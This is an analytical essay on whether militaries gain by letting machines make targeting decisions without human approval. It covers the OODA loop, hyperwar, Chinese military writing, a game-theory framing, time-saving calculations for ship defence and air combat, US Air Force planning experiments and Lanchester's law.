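# Machine-speed engagement and the incentive to be first to remove humans from targeting decisions

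## What is the claim that the first side to remove humans from targeting wins?

Militaries already use software to find and sort targets and to steer weapons towards them, but in most attacks a person still makes the final choice to strike. Some strategists doubt that this arrangement can survive a war between well-equipped rivals, because software can pick a target and fire in less time than a person needs to read a screen. They argue that the first side to let machines decide what to attack will win by fighting faster than its opponents can follow. A government that believes this has a reason to drop human approval early, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

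The argument concerns engagement decisions, meaning decisions to attack a particular target with a particular weapon at a particular time. Delegation means letting a machine make these decisions without a human approving each one. Restraint means keeping human approval even though the technology to remove it exists, so a country that cannot build weapons that operate without it is not exercising restraint.

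### The steps of an engagement

An attack on a single target has five steps: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess. On a warship, radar picks up a fast-moving object. Operators or software work out whether it is a missile, an airliner or a friendly jet. The next step is deciding whether to shoot it down, and with which weapon. The ship launches an interceptor, and the crew or the software checks whether it hit and decides whether to shoot again. All this may take less than a minute. On land, the same steps can be spread across several organisations and take much longer. For example, a satellite photographs a vehicle, analysts study the picture, a headquarters approves the strike and an artillery battery fires hours later.

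In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech given in Brussels in April 2016, Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, described the equipment behind these steps as a "battle network" of three grids. A sensor grid watches the battlefield, a command grid decides what to do and passes on the orders, and an effects grid does the damage. His example was Britain's air defence in the Second World War. Radar and lookouts reported what was coming, underground command posts linked by telephone decided where to mass the fighters, and Spitfires and Hurricanes did the shooting. Any of these grids can use automation while a person still makes the engagement decision, as with a radar that sorts its own echoes or a missile that steers itself to a target an officer has chosen.

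Militaries use three standard terms for human control over an attack. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can stop an attack, but the machine does not need their approval to proceed. A human out of the loop has no part in the attack. Delegation covers the last two arrangements, because nobody has to approve each attack in either. Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes operators as already moving from in the loop to on the loop as the software improves.

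A human veto is less useful when engagements move fast. If the software fires two seconds after it identifies a target, and the operator needs five seconds to understand the display, the operator is nominally on the loop but cannot make an informed veto in time. "Machine speed" means a pace too fast for a human to judge each step before it happens.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that since at least the 1980s countries have had air and missile defences that can fire by themselves when threats arrive too quickly for people to respond. A US Navy crew can switch its ship's defences into an automatic mode, which detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without further human approval. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary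 Robert Work* (Work 2015) explains that Israel's Iron Dome also identifies which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and does not fire at them. Scharre said forces have not used the fully automatic modes widely in combat, and he recalled a couple of friendly-fire incidents with the American Patriot system in 2003.

An incoming missile is also comparatively easy to judge. Scharre gave the harder example of a drone that sees a person in a dark alley, holding something. With enough labelled pictures, software could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can. But recognising a rifle wouldn't show whether the person holding it is an enemy fighter, since in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. The claim about winning concerns the spread of delegation from missile defence to cases like this one.

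### The OODA loop

Much of the reasoning about speed borrows from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of new information in light of what one already knows), deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Each side runs its own loop, and each action changes what the other side has to observe. A side that completes its loop faster can act again before its opponent has finished responding, so the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Scharre described an enemy left reacting to what happened six hours ago, and gave the American advance on Baghdad in 2003 as his example. That example supports the value of speed, but it is weaker evidence for delegating targeting to machines, because the Americans gained their lead by moving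 quickly and bombing the Iraqi command system while people still chose the targets.

### Two ways of moving first

"Moving first" can mean delegating targeting decisions to machines before a rival does, which takes months or years of programming, testing and training. The gain from doing so is the first-mover advantage. "Moving first" can also mean shooting first in a crisis, within hours or minutes, and strategists call the gain from that a first-strike advantage.

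The claim that the first side to remove humans from targeting wins is about adopting automation first, which is different from shooting first. A navy that installs fully automatic missile defences ten years before its neighbour has adopted automation first, but those defences do nothing until somebody attacks. A country whose officers approve every target can still launch a surprise attack. The claim bears on shooting first only if forces that have delegated targeting to machines make a surprise attack more rewarding or waiting more dangerous.

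### Where the claim came from

The claim took its present shape between 2015 and 2017, in Washington and in Chinese military writing at about the same time. In his speech of December 2015 Work put forward a hypothesis: authoritarian governments see people as the weak link in the machine, and so will drift towards full automation. His evidence was slight. He pointed to Soviet planners, who had meant their network of sensors and precision weapons to run entirely by itself, and to a remark by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, that a fully robotic unit might soon conduct operations independently. For the United States, Work wanted humans alone to decide on lethal force, with an exception for defence against attacks at machine speed. He expected humans and machines together to beat either alone, and cited a chess tournament of 2005 in which two amateurs with three computers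 defeated grandmasters and chess programs. (The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.)

In May 2016, Robert Work asked an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping humans, and if the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". The question is hard because Work was supposing that speed might beat good judgement. Machines that decided both faster and better would pose no military dilemma. Breaking Defense reported a blunter warning the same year from Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, who thought the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control against enemies who let their robots fire without it.

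Chinese writers called the point at which human judgement drops out of combat a battlefield "singularity". In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an article on the Chinese military's news site about AI changing the rules of the game, which Scharre later cited as a source for the idea. English-speaking readers know the term mostly through Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Kania found that "certain PLA thinkers" (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) expected combat to reach a point at which human cognition could no longer keep pace with its decisions and tempo. This could happen even if the machines were no wiser than people.

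Kania also judged that the PLA might be less averse than others to taking humans out of the loop to gain an advantage. She qualified this by noting that the PLA also valued collaboration between humans and machines, that it probably worried about keeping control, that she could find no official PLA strategy for AI, and that its officers probably disagreed with one another. Retellings left out some of these qualifications. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* quotes her point that at machine speed a human in the loop could become a liability, under a headline that ends "Humans Are Obsolete".

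The American counterpart is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, used the word in a July 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. In the Second World War it had meant a war with many theatres at once. Husain and Allen redefined it as war that combines the speed of automated decisions with "concurrency of action", meaning many coordinated moves at the same moment. In hyperwar, humans set broad goals and machines make thousands of individual decisions without further input.

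Husain described the consequences in an interview, C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). Hyperwar would shrink the OODA cycle "to nothingness", and in most places it would become almost impossible to keep humans in the loop. He expected it to erode the American lead in training, because algorithms that learn in simulation need no costly flying hours. An older fighter jet without a cockpit might match a newer one with a pilot. If so, the weaker air force has the stronger reason to delegate early. Husain did not recommend delegating everything, and he left the decision to start a war to people. He thought victory would depend partly on the balance between human and machine. A force that kept too much human control would suffer against enemies with tighter loops, while one that gave up too much too soon would lose transparency and safety.

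By December 2020, the claim that faster decisions bring an advantage had become advice to American forces. CNAS (2020) urged them to build networks of humans and machines that would work at near machine speed and reach better decisions faster than any adversary, which would bring a "decisive advantage" in the OODA cycle. The recommendation does not address the harder case in Work's question, where the faster decisions are worse.

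### A competition in speed

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accepts that militaries feel pressure to speed up but questions whether anyone gains from it. He reasons that machines are faster than people, even where a human and a machine together would make better decisions. One state automates more of its operations to get an edge, and its rival, now less secure, automates to keep up. Each state acts rationally, but both end up worse off, because their relative speed may be about the same as before while any war between them would be faster, harder to control and harder to stop. Their forces may also act faster than political leaders can make decisions.

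The pattern is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Scharre rejects the usual phrase "AI arms race" because military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. One estimate put it at $5 billion for the United States in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He does accept the term in its biological sense, as with predators and prey that evolve to outrun each other.

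He cites two precedents. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and the gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. In stock markets, firms that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", sudden plunges in price that no human has time to stop. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but states at war have no regulator above them.

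Scharre's argument that nobody gains is weakest on how quickly the rival catches up. The first state gains little if its rival catches up in a month, but if that takes ten years, the first state may have fought and won a war in the meantime, and the argument fails. Scharre's conclusion therefore holds for rivals who can follow each other reasonably quickly. Work thought they could, because AI came from commercial firms and would be available to everybody. In 2015 he predicted "a lot of fast followers" and said "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". Scharre also notes that armed forces have two incentives not to race, since they want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own troops.

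### How soon, and what Chinese writers now expect

Scharre does not think the singularity is close. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected the next five to ten years to bring more drones with gradually more autonomy, and perhaps isolated uses of autonomous weapons. He thought small swarms and wider use of autonomous weapons might follow in 15 to 20 years, and something approaching hyperwar in 30 or 40. The exception was cyberspace, where attackers and defenders may have to hand control to machines much sooner. Elsewhere, physics limits how fast a war can move, since missiles might need 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos would last hours, and even a very fast ground invasion would take days.

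These are one expert's guesses, and AI has advanced quickly since he made them, so whatever depends on software may well arrive earlier. But better software does not shorten a missile's flight by much, and it does not remove armed forces' caution. Scharre says they are cautious because nobody really knows what works until there is a war. He added that senior American officers speak of keeping humans in the loop, but that this is not official US policy.

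Chinese opinion matters to the claim because much of the American case for hurrying rests on what a less scrupulous rival might do. Recent surveys of Chinese military writing find more doubt than the word "singularity" suggests. Koichiro Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's military leadership, printed in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, and the most popular application was military decision-making, with 40 articles. Many writers expected AI to win the initiative by speeding up commanders' decisions. Some foresaw three phases, ending with AI dominating decisions on the battlefield.

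The same newspaper carried many warnings that uncrewed weapons might escape control or start a war nobody intended, and that operations might move too fast for political leaders to keep up. Some contributors asked for a human in the loop. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on AI anyway because it believes new forms of warfare will make many of the old problems irrelevant.

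Sam Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found a similar mixture in more specialised writing. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers were enthusiastic about faster decisions and more precise targeting, but many also distrusted the systems and feared that unreliable AI could set off or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops. Bresnick cautions that not every writer has access to secret programmes and that censorship may shape what gets published. He does not claim that these writers influence policy.

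The Chinese military author Chai Shan calls air combat under AI decision-making the inevitable future form of air warfare, in a text reported by The Washington Times (2026). Analysts at a US Air Force think tank thought the text had official approval. A separate Chinese military article, covered by DT Next, insists that final decisions rest with human commanders because AI is a black box. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) suggests that enthusiasm might still outweigh caution because PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for a lack of combat experience.

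Statements in favour of human control often concern a higher level of command than targeting decisions. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most Chinese writers want humans to stay in command of autonomous systems, above all at the strategic level, but with only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Engagement decisions are mostly tactical, so a general can remain in command of a campaign even if no human approves individual attacks.

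China's diplomatic position also doesn't commit the PLA to human approval of every strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako notes that Chinese delegates at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons insist that such weapons stay under human control. Yet the ban they propose covers only weapons that are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be switched off, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve in ways that nobody controls. A weapon that lacks any one of these five traits escapes the ban as long as human involvement is "appropriate". Mako places this nearer to a human on the loop than to approval of each attack. None of this shows that the PLA is in a hurry to remove humans.

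### Five propositions inside the claim

"The first side to remove humans wins" sounds like one statement. It contains at least five:

1. Machines make engagement decisions faster than humans do.
2. Decision time is the bottleneck, so that saving it speeds up the whole engagement.
3. The faster side wins engagements.
4. Those wins add up to victory in the war.
5. The lead lasts long enough to matter.

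The claim depends on all five steps. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole claim about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the claim is probably false.

Few people dispute that machines are faster, but it is less certain that human approval is the bottleneck. If approval takes 30 seconds, dropping it shortens a 20-minute strike by 2.5 per cent and a 40-second missile defence by 75 per cent. Scharre mentions that the US Army takes hours to turn a satellite picture into information its gunners can use, and would like to do it in minutes. An army can automate much of that work while an officer still approves every strike.

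As Work argued, whether the faster side wins engagements depends on how good its fast decisions are. A force gains nothing by quickly using up its ammunition on decoys. New weapons have also failed to win wars as predicted. Takagi recalls that theorists in the 1920s expected bombers to win wars by themselves. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, he writes, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. How long the faster side's lead lasts depends on the response lag, the time between one side delegating targeting decisions to machines and its rival responding effectively. The rival may copy the system or find a countermeasure that blunts the advantage without matching the speed.

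A government can feel pressure to delegate without believing all of this. It may fear losing if it stays slow against a rival that has already delegated, even if it doesn't expect to win by going first.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that difference precise. In the simplest case, two rivals each choose either to delegate or to keep restraint, which gives four possible outcomes. The analysis depends on how each side ranks them.

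| Rank for each side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It delegates alone | Both keep restraint |
| Second | Both keep restraint | It delegates alone |
| Third | Both delegate | Both delegate |
| Worst | The rival delegates alone | The rival delegates alone |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by delegating targeting decisions to machines, whatever the other does. A side that delegates gets its best outcome instead of its second-best if its rival holds back, and its third-best instead of its worst if its rival also delegates. Both therefore delegate and get their third-best outcome, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

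In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and delegation if the other delegates. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation can both last, because neither side wants to be the only one to switch. Each state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a state that would happily keep restraint may delegate out of mistrust.

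The two orders differ only in whether a state's first choice is to delegate alone or to have neither side delegate. A large and lasting lead favours delegating alone. If the lead is small, or the rival soon catches up, the state gains only a slight or brief advantage and helps bring about the faster, less controllable war that Scharre describes, so it may well prefer that neither side had delegated.

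Scharre argues that mutual delegation can be worse for both sides than mutual restraint and that falling behind a faster rival is dangerous. Both games include those rankings, so his argument fits either one. He writes of states that want "an edge in speed" and of states that automate "just to keep up", but he doesn't say what a state would do if it were sure that its rival was holding back. The other advocates' arguments for speed differ on whether a rival's restraint would matter. The "decisive advantage" that CNAS promised is a reason to go faster even against a restrained rival, while Husain's warning about tight enemy loops is a reason only if the enemy has them.

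## How much time does removing the human save?

Any lead from delegating first starts with the time that delegation saves. Four things take up the time between the first sign of a target and the moment a weapon reaches it:

Total time = sensing + communication + decision + weapon flight

Sensing means detecting the target and working out what it is. Communication means passing data and orders between sensors, headquarters and weapons. The decision is the choice of whether to engage, and weapon flight runs from launch to impact. Removing the human shortens the decision and, if the operator is far away, saves the time signals take to reach the operator and return. It does not increase the radar's range or the missile's speed.

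### A worked example

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and an officer needs 15 seconds to check the radar picture and approve a shot. These are round numbers for illustration. The last row of the table adds a planned strike on a fixed target, with the same 15-second check.

| Situation | Total time | Share taken by the check |
|---|---|---|
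| Radar picks up the missile at 27 km | 90 seconds | One sixth |
| Radar picks up the missile at 3 km | 10 seconds | More than all of it |
| Planned strike on a fixed target | 30 minutes | Under 1 per cent |

If the ship detects the missile at 27 km, the officer can make the 15-second check and still leave 75 seconds to shoot the missile down. Radar echoes from the waves can hide a low-flying missile until it is 3 km away, in which case it hits before the officer has finished. In the planned strike, a 15-second delay would make no noticeable difference. The value of saving those 15 seconds therefore depends on the deadline.

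The check also lets the missile come 4.5 km closer. One check makes little difference, but the delays add up if an officer must approve every shot. Suppose the ship's interceptors fly at 900 metres a second and cannot hit anything closer than 2.5 km, and that the ship learns at once whether each has missed. If the missile is 27 km away at the start, a ship that fires without any check gets eight attempts, one after another. It gets seven if an officer approves the target once and the machine then keeps shooting at it, and three if the officer must approve every shot.

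Human checks take longer when there are many targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the example of a swarm of 103 small drones that the Pentagon demonstrated in October 2016. One officer who spent 15 seconds on each drone would need almost 26 minutes, and ten officers would need nearly three. The officer could instead approve an attack on the whole swarm in 15 seconds, but would then not judge each drone separately.

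A hypersonic missile arrives sooner whether a person or a machine approved the launch, so its owner gets the extra speed without delegating the decision. The pressure to delegate is on the defender, who has less time to respond. A missile at 1,500 metres a second covers the same 27 km in 18 seconds, which leaves three seconds after the officer's check. A state can thus push its rival towards delegation by buying faster missiles, while its own officers still approve every strike.

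### Ship, base and vehicle defences

Machines have long fired by themselves in the part of war that leaves the least time to react. On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired a cruise missile towards the American destroyer USS Gravely. It came within a mile before the ship's Phalanx, an automated close-range gun, shot it down, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Such missiles fly at around 1,100 km an hour, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024), which is close to the 300 metres a second in the example. At one mile the missile was about five seconds from the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, with about 40 seconds to spare.

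The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* noted that it was unclear how the missile had got past the destroyer's longer-range defences. The episode shows how little time the last line of defence has, but it is not evidence that slow human approval let the missile through.

People have stayed in the loop against much faster weapons. In a CBS interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the US Fifth Fleet, said that a Houthi missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. He was talking about ballistic missiles that travel at about Mach 5, according to Rev's transcript *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. They fly more than four times as fast as the missile that nearly hit the Gravely,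 yet the captain still has time to decide, and the decision takes up between an eighth and a fifth of the flight time. A crew's warning time depends on how far away it detects the missile as well as on the missile's speed.

When crews don't have even nine seconds, they can turn to automatic modes. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four systems that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger each time. Three are defensive: Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles. The fourth is the Harpy type of loitering munition, which circles over an area looking for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. The need for speed explains why the defensive systems are automated better than it explains why Harpy is, since Harpy may circle for hours before it attacks.

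Armed forces accept automatic defences for reasons besides lack of time. Altmann and Sauer point out that these systems are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-programmed actions in fairly orderly surroundings. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* notes that a ship at sea also has few bystanders near it, so the risk of hitting the wrong thing is comparatively low. A soldier facing an armed stranger may have just as little time, but without any of these advantages.

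Tank crews have the least time to respond. Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, use radar to spot an incoming rocket and destroy it just before it hits. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in half a second. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, so nobody in the tank could judge the threat and press a button in time. The crew chooses when to switch the system on, and after that the system fires without their input.

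### Air combat

In a close-range dogfight the pilots also act in fractions of a second. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated fights, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. The simulation favoured the software by giving it better information than any real fighter's sensors provide. According to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, the software had perfect information about both aircraft, which helped it exploit its very precise control.

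The software was then installed in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The aircraft flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023 and about two dozen similar flights by the following May, when Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the software were beating human pilots. Frank Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the cockpit for one of these flights. According to Defense One (2024), he told reporters that the contest was roughly even against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that a less experienced pilot would have lost. These were early impressions from a small number of flights, and Kendall strongly supported the programme.

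By September 2026, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Standard F-16s now carry a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control while staying in the cockpit to supervise (DARPA, 2026). The next step is combat beyond visual range, where fighters shoot at radar tracks from tens of kilometres away. DARPA's programme manager said many hard questions remain about how well AI will perform there and how far to trust it. In November, drone fighters flew in formation and practised tactics for such combat (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

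The trials test flying, so they don't measure how much time an air force would save by dropping human approval of attacks. In a dogfight, a pilot adjusts the controls continuously and no supervisor could approve each movement, so an air force that lets AI fly has already removed humans from those decisions. Firing a missile is a separate decision. A missile averaging 1,000 metres a second would take 50 seconds to reach a target 50 km away, so a ten-second approval would add a fifth to the time before impact. That delay could matter a great deal against an enemy who is about to shoot back, though much less than a ten-second delay would in a dogfight.

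The US Air Force separates the two decisions in its new drone fighters, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed jets. In July 2026, one built by Anduril fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Software received the target's track and an operator told the aircraft to engage, according to The War Zone. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a rival design from General Atomics fired a missile in November, and that the Air Force wants more than 150 of these drones by the end of the decade.

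The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes a general as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". How much the human decides depends on those parameters. A pilot could make a single engagement decision by naming one aircraft, or delegate many by telling the drone to shoot at anything hostile in a large area.

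The technology would probably allow the Air Force to drop the operator's approval in some situations. Pentagon policy does not require that approval, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so the Air Force keeps it by choice. According to Military Times (2026), Kendall, now out of office, said in July 2026 that commanders should "let the AI do it" once they are confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. He also praised AI for never being tired or afraid. Because his test is the quality of the decision, an air force that followed it would wait until the machine's judgement was better, even if the machine had been faster for years.

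### Remotely operated drones

A drone with an operator on another continent has an extra delay, because pictures must reach the operator and commands must travel back. Altmann and Sauer argue that removing the link to the operator gives a "clear tactical advantage" over a slower, remotely controlled opponent. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 0.24 seconds to go up to it and down again. A picture and the command sent in response need at least 0.48 seconds in total. Compressing the video and relaying the signal on the ground add to the delay.

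A jet flying at 250 metres a second moves 120 metres during a 0.48-second satellite delay, so aiming a gun over that link in a dogfight is hopeless. The delay is irrelevant to an operator who has watched a house for an hour before a strike. The problem can also be avoided without delegating the decision to attack. If the drone flies itself and the operator only approves the attack, the signal delay counts once, and the operator takes far longer than half a second to think. Link delay is therefore a good reason to automate flying but a poor reason to automate engagement decisions. Jamming is a better reason, because an operator cannot approve an attack when the drone has lost its link.

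Operators still approve most attacks by large, remotely flown drones. These aircraft are slow and mostly hunt targets that stay in view for minutes or hours, so removing the operator's approval would have saved little time.

### Timing people against software

Measurements exist for decisions made at a headquarters. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Officials said in a release quoted by Breaking Defense that crews with software in DASH-1 produced three times as many valid solutions to battle problems, and that machine errors were on a par with human ones.

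DASH-2 dealt only with choosing the best available weapon for destroying a target that somebody has already identified. Seven teams of developers watched crews at work and had two weeks to build tools for them. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters different figures, saying that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

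Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used those numbers to calculate that the software was 400 times faster, measured in plans per second. The wait for a set of plans fell from 960 seconds to eight, which is 120 times faster. Neither figure includes the time needed to check the plans. Claude said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. According to the official account, the software was as accurate as people, although the account also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time before a possible fix.

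Checking takes away much of the speed, but not all of it. Suppose an expert needs one minute to check a plan and spots every error. Checking all ten plans would take ten minutes, only modestly better than 16. But a commander usually needs just one plan that works. If 70 per cent are valid, the expert finds one after about a minute and a half on average. The whole job is then roughly ten times faster than before, and a human still approves the result.

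At DASH-3 in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the human crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. The crews and the AI tools both had about 20 pages of briefing material, and the crews forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand, which it might not have time to do against a real enemy. Colonel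 John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If all 13 took equally long, cutting one step from 19 minutes to 1 minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent. To save more, planners have to automate several steps and connect them.

The Air Force tried this in May 2026 in a larger experiment called MASH, which joined tools for three steps: working out what can be done to a target, matching weapons to it, and building the full plan. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that, according to one captain, a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and the tool let them finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This is one participant's estimate, and Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees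 Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force was still analysing the data in July.

In all these experiments, people kept the final decision. The time savings came from preparing decisions faster, so a state can have them without delegating engagement decisions. Yet the savings may also increase the pressure to delegate. When a crew needs 16 minutes to match weapons to targets, a 15-second approval takes up about 1.5 per cent of the combined time. When software does the matching in eight seconds, the same approval takes up about two thirds. The approving officer then starts to look like the bottleneck. But if the missile flies for ten minutes, the approval is still only about 2 per cent of the total time to impact.

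### Do weapons and supplies set the pace?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the pace of a war depends on ships, trucks and factories. The Red Sea campaign offers some support for this. CBS News reported that in the campaign's first months the US Navy fired about 100 of its Standard missiles, which can cost up to $4 million each, sometimes at drones worth perhaps $10,000. Military Times (2024) reported doubts about how long destroyers could keep this up with the limited number of missiles they carry.

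A ship that has 90 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile would run out after 45 engagements. Dropping a 15-second human check from every engagement would save about 11 minutes in total, while sailing to a port to reload can take days. Stockpiles also limit whole countries. In ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, Kendall was asked about the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI helped the United States draw up target lists, and said that countries generally fight with what they have stockpiled beforehand. A force that picks targets faster than its factories can replace the missiles will run out sooner.

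The objection holds for the length of campaigns but not for ships under attack. The 11 minutes are an average over many engagements, so they don't show how little time a crew has when a single missile appears at 3 km. If the crew loses the ship because the check took too long, it can't use the 80 interceptors left on board.

Mobile targets fall in between. Suppose a missile launcher fires and drives away ten minutes later. Finding it and passing on its position takes four minutes, and the weapon needs five minutes to get there, which leaves one minute to plan and approve the strike. A staff that needs 19 minutes to make a plan will be too late. If software makes the plan in ten seconds, an officer can spend 15 seconds approving it and the weapon can still arrive in time.

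## Do faster engagement decisions win battles and wars?

Deciding faster can save a ship from a missile or catch a launcher before it drives away. Winning a war takes a great many such successes, and they have to add up to something the enemy can't repair, replace or outlast.

### How small gains could add up

Boyd thought that speed, besides destroying a few extra targets, could make an opposing army collapse while most of its weapons still worked. In his account, a side that gets inside its opponent's OODA loop makes the opponent's orders out of date before the troops can carry them out. After several rounds of this, the opponent's units no longer act together.

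Gains from faster fire can also compound. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled battles in which every fighter on each side can shoot at every fighter on the other. A side's strength in such a battle is its rate of effective fire multiplied by the square of its numbers, because each early kill also removes an enemy who would have shot back. If two forces of 100 drones differ only in that one shoots twice as often, the faster side destroys all 100 opponents and has about 71 drones left.

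Much smaller advantages matter too. If each attack takes ten minutes and dropping human approval saves 15 seconds, the rate of fire rises by under 3 per cent. If the two sides fought until one had no drones left, the faster side would still win with about 16 remaining.

Lanchester's law also shows the limits of speed. A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its rate of fire, so 141 drones are a match for 100 that shoot twice as fast. The model assumes that nobody runs out of ammunition, everyone can find a target, and both sides fight to the end.

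American commanders make a version of Boyd's argument. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI helped his leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials also valued how quickly software picks new targets after a strike, because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before they could recover. ARI makes a more modest claim, that shorter decision cycles materially affect tactical outcomes.

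### The human as a bottleneck

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a person at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole cycle, however good the surrounding software becomes. If AI cuts the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, nearly all the time that remains is human thinking. An opponent that has removed the human could then complete many cycles for every one of ours.

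The article adds that human review often provides little safety for the time it takes. Nobody can reread all the intelligence behind a machine-made target list during a fast operation, so reviewers only look quickly for obvious mistakes. At worst, they approve targets without checking them, which delays the attack and makes it no safer.

The article's figures come from computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes two days to approve a repair may therefore be too late. But an attack on a computer network has no flight time and uses no missiles, so these figures are weak evidence about bombing. The article treats lethal weapons as the harder case and does not recommend a rush to full autonomy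 for them.

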